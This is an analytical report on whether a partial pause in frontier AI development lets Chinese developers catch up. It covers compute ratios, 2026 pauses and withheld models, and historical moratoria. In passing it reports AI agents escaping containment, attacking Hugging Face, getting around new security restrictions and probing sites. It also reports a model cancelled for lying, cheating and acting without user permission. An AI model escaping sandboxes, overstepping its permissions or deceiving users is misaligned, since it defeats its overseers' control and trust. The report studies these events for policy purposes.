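| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead at either rate of growth. But if Huang and Ding are right that controls themselves speed up Chinese chipmaking, strict controls with strong growth should be compared with a looser policy with weak growth. Strict controls would then give the United States a bigger advantage in 2027, but by 2030 the ratio would be 5 under either policy. Strict controls would therefore suit a country that planned to slow down soon better than one that planned to slow down later.

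### The compute lead during a pause

Stopping research does not use up a compute lead, and the leader can keep adding chips. Under the kind of pacing Parrack proposes, companies continue to sell AI, so they still have income and a reason to build data centres. If China put half of its AI compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China.

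The lead would shrink if the pause also stopped investment, for example because investors no longer expected better models to sell. If the United States started with nine times China's compute and added no chips, China would catch up in just over three years by doubling its compute every year, or in 19 months by doubling it every six months, as Gan assumes. Six months without new American chips would cut the ratio to about 6.4 at the slower rate and 4.5 at the faster one. A company that paused alone would be more exposed, because its American rivals could rent the capacity or buy the chips that it didn't.

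A follower can still overtake a leader that pauses, even if the leader has more chips. But when the leader restarts, it can use its extra chips to do research faster than the follower and regain first place sooner than the simple model suggests.

This insurance weakens as Chinese production grows. If the ratio between developers fell in proportion to the ratio between the countries, Rhodium Group's lowest figure for 2030 would leave a leading American developer with only about 1.2 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, compared with 3.5 times now. Parrack also considers the possibility of China pooling its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. That project could then have more compute than any one American developer, even if the United States as a whole remained well ahead.

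## AI models withheld and training delayed in 2026

A large compute lead would help a leader recover from a pause, but it is hard to tell without examples how much of its lead it would lose first. Several times in 2026, American companies withheld models, had to withdraw them, or interrupted training while their rivals carried on. No Chinese developer took the lead during these interruptions, but all of them were short, and several affected only sales and releases while research continued.

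| Episode | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 7 | General sale | Anthropic's research, use by selected defenders | Nine weeks until Anthropic sold a model of similar general capability |
| Commerce Department order, from June 12 | Access to two Anthropic models | Sale of older models | 19 days |
| OpenAI's two pauses, July to October | Training of its most capable models | ChatGPT and other public services, at least in the second pause | Two weeks, then six to eleven days |
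| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model, from November | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research, sale of existing models | At least six weeks |

These episodes have no comparison group, because nobody can observe what Moonshot or Z.ai would have built if Anthropic and OpenAI had carried on as usual. The effects would also be hard to detect. In the simple model of catching up, a complete six-week stop shortens the leader's lead by about 1.4 months, while estimates of Kimi K3's lag in July ranged from 1.2 to 5.3 months depending on the index.

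Companies also choose when to pause. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley suggests that American companies worried less about China by November because distillation had become harder and their own research had accelerated. If so, they paused when the risk of Chinese developers catching up was unusually low, and a pause at a worse moment could carry more risk.

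### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on general sale. Selected defenders used it to find software vulnerabilities. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein cites reports from June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were also working on offensive operations at the US National Security Agency, but he does not say which models they used.

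Withholding the model did not noticeably slow Anthropic's research. METR later found that the company's progress had accelerated since October 2025, a period that includes the months after the announcement.

Withholding the model also did not keep its hacking abilities scarce for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was only slightly weaker at hacking, in the same month. OpenAI could hardly have trained it in response to an announcement less than four weeks earlier. The two companies had been approaching the same level at the same time, so one company's restraint could delay wide access only until the other was ready to sell its own model.

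| Model | Time after Mythos Preview | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Under four weeks | Slightly weaker at hacking |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 weeks | Within about a point on the general ECI |
| Kimi K3 | 14 weeks | Much weaker at building exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 weeks | Five points lower on Epoch AI's hacking index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights) | 30 weeks | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the general Progress Index |

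Followers took longer to catch up. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Ten weeks later, China's Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios reported that it rivalled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on "key benchmarks", and saw this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

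The release of Kimi K3 did not show that Amodei was wrong. He had been talking about hacking, and in the joint British and American test Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at building exploits.

GLM-5.3 is a more serious challenge to Amodei's estimate. In July, AISI had warned that its results for earlier open-weight models didn't predict whether later ones would repeat the jump in hacking skills that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, repeated most of that jump. CAISI estimated that it lagged by four months, which would put it level with the models of mid-April, and Lambert thought it had already reached Mythos Preview's level.

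It was still five points short on Epoch AI's scores. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is at the bottom of Amodei's range, and CAISI's figure is lower still. Amodei therefore seems to have somewhat overestimated the American lead.

Epoch AI's scores also give a rough estimate of when an open-weight model would catch up. The best closed models gained about one point a month between April and October, or about two a month counting from March, before the April jump. At those rates, an open-weight developer starting from GLM-5.3's score in August would gain the remaining five points between late October and mid-January. That implies open-weight models would take roughly seven to nine months to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

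Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out during or just before that window, and either could have closed the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 on a general index, but that doesn't show it closed the gap, because its predecessor also did much better on general tests than on exploits.

There is little sign that withholding Mythos Preview greatly slowed followers, who seem to have approached it about as quickly as they matched models on open sale. GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's scores when it was announced, while GLM-5.2 had been four months behind Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone in a permitted country could buy. But Chinese developers could learn from GPT-5.5 from April and from Fable 5 from June, so this comparison can't show what would have happened if all the leaders had withheld their models.

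### The order to withdraw two models

On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. The department cited national security but, according to Goldstein, did not define the concern. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. It restored them on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

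The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid training. It might still have hindered research if it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers could use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI or Google.

The episode makes it harder to believe that Moonshot's Kimi K3 owed much of its ability to distillation from Fable 5, as US agencies later implied, unless Moonshot collected data very quickly. Fable 5 had gone on sale on June 9, so it was probably one of the two models. If so, it was off the market for 19 of the 37 days between its release and Kimi K3's, which left Moonshot only 18 days to collect its answers and train on them. Kimi K3 could still have learned a good deal from older American models.

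### OpenAI's interrupted training

OpenAI's pauses were closer to what opponents of a partial pause worry about, because OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. On July 20, it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company halted training for two weeks late that month. In August, it announced tighter security. On September 20, another agent got around the new restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25.

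This time, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and also stopped using them internally with outside tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for programmers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI was also preparing more than 20 product launches for its developer conference that week, according to Reece's *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026).

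OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, with internet access barred during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The second pause lasted eleven days if it began on the day of the escape, and six if it began with the announcement. The two pauses took up 20 to 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, or roughly 30%. OpenAI probably lost more time than that, because it decided not to restart the training run in which the second agent had escaped.

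OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In an interview that Reece quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment. It also tended to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Cancelling a release costs sales, but OpenAI kept whatever its researchers had learned from building the model.

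Parrack estimates that failed training runs, the pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could have avoided some of these setbacks, so planned restraint might delay a developer less than it appears to. This depends largely on whether slower work would have prevented the escapes.

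The pauses improved OpenAI's security but did not make it reliable. The September escape happened a month after OpenAI announced its new protections, though 北京商报 reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so pauses of one or two weeks were evidently too short to find every vulnerability.

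OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Reece thought Opus 5.5's price and quality had already drawn some customers away from OpenAI. All three models were probably far along in development by the time OpenAI stopped, so their releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pauses.

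Anthropic also interrupted some of its work after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs in July and August and finding three cases in which its own models had escaped. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning settings and paused non-essential training. Two of the three leaders were dealing with similar problems at about the same time, which makes it harder to tell what OpenAI lost relative to its closest rival.

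The US government did not use the September pause to slow anyone else. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that week to share information about AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

### Anthropic's delay

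Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a leading developer choosing to slow down without an emergency. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

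Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, so Anthropic can use the time and chips to refine models it has already pretrained. It also continued its smaller-scale research. Rojas reports that Amodei expected this research to make up some of the delay, though "far from all". Anthropic also kept selling its existing models. It should therefore lose less than it would from a complete six-week stop.

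Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. Outsiders can't yet tell how much pretraining Anthropic would have done in those weeks.

Anthropic's staff transfers may set it back more than the six-week delay, because they could slow the development of several future models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security and related work for an indefinite period, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

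According to Rojas, Anthropic had also taken two less visible steps: it held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and limited internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further.

The last measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experiment. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

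Such a wait delays research by much less than its own length, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, waiting 14 days would delay research by about three days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 days. Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out only 69 days apart. A company that released models at that rate and waited 90 days would finish the next model before it could use the current one for research.

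Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. That is weak evidence about the race with China, since shareholders may care more about sales and regulation than about who has the best model in 2027.

### Did anyone follow?

By December 3, no rival was reported to have announced a slowdown in response to Anthropic's. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argued that all developers had to follow the same rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

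According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit or explain who would enforce it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the idea the week before, so the proposal was not purely a reaction to Anthropic. OpenAI's pauses had followed security failures, not restraint by a competitor.

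A few days is too short to judge whether others will follow, and the effect on Anthropic's position will take much longer to appear. If pretraining starts in January and lasts three months, and Anthropic then takes as long to release the model as it did with Mythos, the model will not be public until about August 2027.

By then, it will be difficult to separate the effects of Anthropic's decision from those of other changes. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, eleven days before the announcement. If Chinese developers release fewer models in 2027, the cause could be either a shortage of chips or the loss of a leader to copy.

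## Moratoria and one-sided rules in other fields

The AI pauses of 2026 were too short and too recent to show whether work moves elsewhere when one side holds back. Biologists have worked under longer restrictions, and economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. These cases help separate two ways others can catch up. They may continue as before, or they may do extra work because one side has stopped.

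### The American limit on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells, first isolated by a University of Wisconsin laboratory in 1998, can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers grow them as lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying, and creating a new line usually destroys an embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research only on lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study newer lines. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

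Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. For each year up to 2007, they counted how many papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 important early papers on these cells. To allow for the general spread of science to other countries, they made the same counts for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. This technique also emerged in the United States in 1998 but faced no such limit.

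Compared with that field, US stem cell output was 35–40% lower than expected. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but only 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Output had already fallen by about half in 2001. Research takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced that August can explain little of the 2001 drop. Furman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election discouraged researchers. If so, part of the loss came from researchers expecting a restriction before one existed.

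Scientists at the richest institutions recovered first. The top 25 American universities were almost back to normal after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. The recovery began before states awarded their first grants for research projects in December 2005, so state money can't have started it.

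Owen-Smith and McCormick's earlier count, *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006), had looked more alarming. It identified 132 papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American publications fell clearly behind foreign ones. Among the papers whose journals were compared, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international collaborations. But American institutions were still entering the field. They made up 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004, and US papers appeared in more influential journals on average. Owen-Smith and McCormick expected the gap to grow if the trends continued, though they thought the United States could still close it.

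### Did the loss last?

Most later counts suggest it didn't. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) found a steady American share of experimental papers. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found the American share had grown.

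| Study | Stem cell papers counted | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Löser and colleagues | 2002–2006 | 41.2% |
| Löser and colleagues | 2007–2011 | 41.6% |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1999–2010 | 34%, the same as for RNA interference |
| Moon and Cho | 1998–2001 | 22% |
| Moon and Cho | 2002–2005 | 30% |
| Moon and Cho | 2006–2008 | 31% |

One comparison of 16 countries points the other way. It credited American scientists with 47% of papers on RNA interference but only 36% of those on human embryonic stem cells, according to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*.

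Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of stem cell research. Moon and Cho point out that the United States looks weaker when researchers count papers that cite the early breakthroughs, as Furman and colleagues did, than when they count papers that use the cells. Löser and colleagues also object to the comparison with RNA interference, which requires neither rare cells nor unusual skills. But if RNA interference spread abroad faster for that reason, the comparison would understate the American loss in stem cells.

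The limit held back the work it targeted. Moon and Cho found that the American share of papers on creating new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while China's and Britain's shares each rose by about 17 percentage points. These percentages are based on very few papers. The American share for all of 1998–2008 was 24%, so it must have recovered to roughly 27% in 2006–2008, while the limit was still in force. Collaboration with foreign scientists helped the American share recover.

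Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which researchers said American reluctance had given them a chance to make a difference in the field. Stricter rules seem to have moved more of the work to other countries. Countries that heavily restricted embryonic stem cell research, such as Germany and Italy, together produced 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells. Countries with permissive rules produced 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers.

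Companies cut back too, although they didn't need federal money. In *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects*, Huang and Jong (2019) studied 570 cell therapy projects worldwide. When the outlook for public funding worsened, American firms started fewer projects and abandoned more of them. Foreign firms did not start fewer projects, and the number of new American projects rose quickly after 2009, according to Universiteit Leiden's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019).

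Restrictions have since returned. In January 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines while it reviewed whether scientists still needed the cells, according to *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026).

### How far stem cells resemble AI

As in AI, knowledge crossed borders easily and rival countries were ready to use it. Foreign laboratories could also keep building on an American product. Two thirds of the papers in Owen-Smith and McCormick's count used cell lines from Wisconsin. Anyone who has a cell line can make more of it, as with an open-weight model. An AI developer that wants to expand, however, has to keep obtaining chips, because it can't copy the ones it has.

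The American limit was also much milder than an AI pause. The United States led the field and continued most of the research. Federal spending on human embryonic stem cell research was only about $24 million in 2005, an amount that donors and states could replace. Frontier AI costs far more, but companies already pay for it, so a cut in public funding would barely slow it. A law that stopped companies from training models would be closer to the German or Italian restrictions, which had a larger effect.

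The timescales also differ. American stem cell research took until about 2007 to recover. If the leading AI developers paused, followers four to seven months behind could catch up in far less time than that recovery took.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the altered bacteria could cause disease. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California recommended that work resume under strict rules, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

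The moratorium shows that scientists in rival laboratories can stop together without a law. Because researchers abroad stopped too, it doesn't show what happens when only one country holds back. The scientists also gave up relatively little. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the ban covered only certain experiments, such as those with animal tumour viruses. Related methods for reading and building DNA advanced considerably in the meantime, and there was hardly any industry with sales to lose.

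The rules that came afterwards are a better test of whether work moves elsewhere. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) recounts how three American groups were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin by 1978. Anyone using natural human genes needed a laboratory with the highest containment level, and few American scientists could get access to one. A Harvard team went to Porton Down, a military research centre in England, and a researcher from the University of California, San Francisco, went to France. Both attempts failed, partly because of contaminated materials. Genentech, a new Californian company, built its insulin genes artificially, which the rules didn't cover, and succeeded that August without leaving the state.

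Access to a suitable laboratory seems to have mattered at least as much to the Harvard team's trip to England as looser British rules, which The Harvard Crimson (1978) gave as the reason. Walter Gilbert, who led the team, recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that they had to shower in and out of the laboratory and had gas masks at hand.

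AI researchers can carry their knowledge abroad just as easily, but a frontier training run needs far more equipment than Gilbert's team could take on a plane. Genentech's success suggests that developers can also look for methods a rule doesn't cover. A limit on pretraining, for example, might lead AI companies to put more effort into later stages of training. NIH had leverage that AI regulators lack, because it paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withhold the money.

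### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study how it might become more dangerous. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of risky proposals. In July 2026, it announced a policy that bars federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

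Nobody seems to have measured whether foreign laboratories did more of this work between 2014 and 2017. The pause affected so few projects that a shift would be hard to detect. As with AI, an accident in one country could harm people everywhere, and moving the work to a less careful laboratory could make an accident more likely. But the commercial stakes were small, and most of the researchers depended on public grants, so their government could stop them by withholding funds far more easily than it could stop an AI company that way.

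### Carbon leakage

Climate economists measure displacement as carbon leakage, the rise in emissions abroad that a country's cuts cause, as a share of those cuts. If a country emits 100 tonnes less and others emit 14 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 14%. It happens partly because factories in countries with weaker rules win business from factories in countries with stricter ones. The cuts also reduce demand for coal, oil and gas, which makes these fuels cheaper for other countries, so they burn more.

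In 2014, the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies and found that most estimates of carbon leakage were between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. When the models included a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%. A few models that assume industry can relocate very easily produce leakage above 100%. Studies of actual leakage under the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little or none, though permit prices were low for years and vulnerable industries received many permits free.

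The simple model of catching up allows a similar calculation for AI. After a twelve-month stop, a follower that started four months behind with an independent pace of 0.8 is six months ahead, so it has undone half of the delay. The share undone falls to 27% with an independent pace of 0.5 and to 7% with a pace of 0.2. If the stop ends before the follower has caught up, it delays the frontier by its full length. As the stop gets very long, the share undone approaches the independent pace.

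The calculation assumes that the follower doesn't speed up, but a real pause could help it by leaving more chips or researchers available, much as cheaper fuel helps a foreign factory. Export controls reduce this effect between countries, as the charge on imports does for carbon.

Carbon leakage tends to build up slowly because steel and cement plants take years to plan and build, whereas a trailing AI developer could pass a halted leader in months. Where the work ends up also matters much more in AI, because the danger from a model depends on who builds it and how carefully, while a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted.

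## Estimates and arguments on whether a partial pause backfires

Carbon leakage usually cancels only part of a country's emissions cuts, but opponents of a partial AI pause argue that it could leave the world in more danger than no pause at all. Few published arguments on either side include numbers, and those that do depend heavily on one or two assumptions.

### The case that a pause makes things worse

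After the open letter of 2023, opponents predicted that a pause in only some countries would push research towards less careful developers. They expected the researchers least worried about safety to join foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries that had not paused. Governments outside the agreement would invest more because they would have a chance to leap ahead.

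The history of stem cell research partly supports this, since the most tightly restricted work did move abroad for a time. But a biologist could continue in a suitable foreign laboratory, while an AI researcher who moved to China would join an industry already short of chips, where extra researchers would help less than extra chips.

The same opponents worried that capabilities might jump when the pause ended. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could suddenly train much larger models than before, leaving no time to test safeguards on intermediate models. The opponents expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times as large after ten years.

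That rate of improvement is not a major concern for a short pause. A dollar would buy 15% more computing power after six months and 32% more after a year. The jump in training compute when the pause ended could be much larger if the leading developers kept buying chips in the meantime. If their compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, they would have four times as much after a year. A rule that let training runs grow only gradually after the pause would reduce the risk of a sudden jump.

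These two objections also partly offset each other. If followers pass the old frontier during the pause, the world sees the intermediate models, although less careful developers build them. If followers don't get that far, the restart may be more abrupt, but the leaders are still ahead.

Another early objection to a pause was that safety researchers need strong models to study. This objection was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. In September 2026, Amodei described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

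Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues on economic grounds against a unilateral pause. Precautions such as closer monitoring during training take time and cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, others would catch up, and companies would take more risks to compete. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.) This fits the race models in which close competition makes everyone less careful. But on Decker's account, a lead is valuable because a company can use it to improve safety, and pausing is one way to do that, so the argument counts only against pauses that waste the lead.

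Politicians tend to put the point more bluntly. Mike Johnson warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge, but he did not estimate the size of that edge. Leavy (2026) took the same side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised President Trump's posts about winning the AI race.

### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander argued in November 2025 that safety rules would only slightly reduce America's lead over China, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Testing whether a model could attack infrastructure or help make weapons might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the full cost of the rules to about 1% of a training run.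 Later rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2% increase in costs shortens the lead by three to six days.

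The result depends on the rules staying cheap. Alexander also considers a case in which governments pass ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost, which by the same conversion would use up about four to seven months of lead. Chinese models were about that far behind on most measures in 2026.

The estimate also covers testing and disclosure, not a pause. A company that stops training for six weeks loses up to six weeks of its lead, however little it spends on safety in that time. A tenfold advantage in compute has not produced a lead of one to two years in models, because followers also copy the leaders. The calculation is a good answer to the claim that safety tests will let China win the race, but it doesn't show that the leaders can stop training without losing their lead.

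For comparison, selling advanced chips to China could also shrink the American lead. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the United States allowed sales of advanced chips. If the ratio of total compute fell from ten to two, the American lead would shrink by eight to 17 months on Alexander's conversion. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, likewise called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

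Alexander therefore finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules want to sell China more chips. The main example is David Sacks, who opposed such rules as a White House adviser while trying to loosen export controls.

Safety rules might even lengthen the lead over less careful developers. Requirements to protect data centres keep out spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules now could also prevent a much harsher reaction after an accident. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has estimated how large they are.

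### Spending a compute advantage on safety

Parrack defends something closer to a real slowdown, starting from an estimate that a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore guesses that, if both had equally capable AI, the American developer would do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of its compute advantage.

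On these figures, the American developer could match the Chinese developer's research speed with 29% of its own compute. Or it could use twice the Chinese developer's total compute for research and still have 43% of its own left for safety and security. Parrack expects the American developer's lead to grow even in that case.

This result depends on how steeply research speed rises with compute and how much more compute the American developer has. If research speed rose less steeply than Parrack assumes, for example with the 0.3 power of compute, the American advantage would be 1.5 instead of 1.9. Under Parrack's assumption, the advantage would be 1.4 if the American developer had only twice as much compute as its counterpart.

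The argument also leaves out copying. Matching a rival's research speed preserves a lead only if the rival learns nothing from the leader. American and Chinese models have recently advanced at roughly the same speed, so if American research is 1.9 times as fast, copying must make up the difference. Without copying, the Chinese developer would advance at about 0.53 times the American pace. In the simple model of catching up, if an American developer cut its research compute to twice its rival's, its four-month lead would shrink to just under two months. It would still be ahead, so Parrack's main conclusion holds, but the lead would grow only if the United States also reduced copying.

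Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail:

- **China might pool its chips when the United States can't.** If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a single American company would need more than a ninth of the American total to outmatch a project that used every Chinese chip.
- **Export controls might fail.** This is the most serious of the three, because the whole argument rests on the ratio of compute, and the IFP projections suggest that chip sales could shrink it quickly.
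- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Even with equally capable models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. That would help against ordinary cyberattacks. It would help less if a slightly better model could do things that no number of weaker ones can.

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

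In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

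Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well. But according to the Associated Press, he also says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

A slowdown can gain more time than the length of the lead, because the leader keeps moving. If the critical capabilities are two years away at full speed, the leader would reach them about ten months later at 70% of full speed and two years later at half speed. But a leader can stay at half speed indefinitely without being overtaken only if its followers' independent pace is no more than half the leader's full speed.

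In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on the general idea. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The government could block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up. To limit how fast AI improves AI, the law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to enhance future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

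According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The essay backs three bills on chip controls. Amodei's plan therefore relies on the same advantage as Parrack's and would weaken for the same reasons.

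Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add up to 84 days if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control. Häggström presents this estimate as generous because it assumes no progress during the waits, when research would actually continue with the previous model. If each new model speeds up research by 20%, the six waits would delay research by about 14 days in total.

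A delay that short also uses up almost none of the lead. The basic difficulty with any one-sided slowdown is that the leader gives its rivals as much time to catch up as it gains for safety. Lotz reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, but six weeks is very little to someone who thinks safety will take years.

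In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works on pacing at the AI Futures Project, thinks it will take years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two away. If it takes many years, a 12-month lead is too short, and the United States needs an agreement with China. If Amodei is right that good engineering and a moderate slowdown can make the risk very small, a domestic policy might be enough. Neither Lifland nor Amodei can point to a test that would settle how long the work will take.

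### Does a lead of a few months matter?

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states could build AI first would be a weaker argument against a pause if the American lead were longer. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028, which would leave room for a much longer pause. In the simple model of catching up, a follower 12 months behind would need between 13 and 24 months to reach the level where the leaders stopped, depending on how fast it progresses independently. The United States would therefore still be ahead after a one-year pause.

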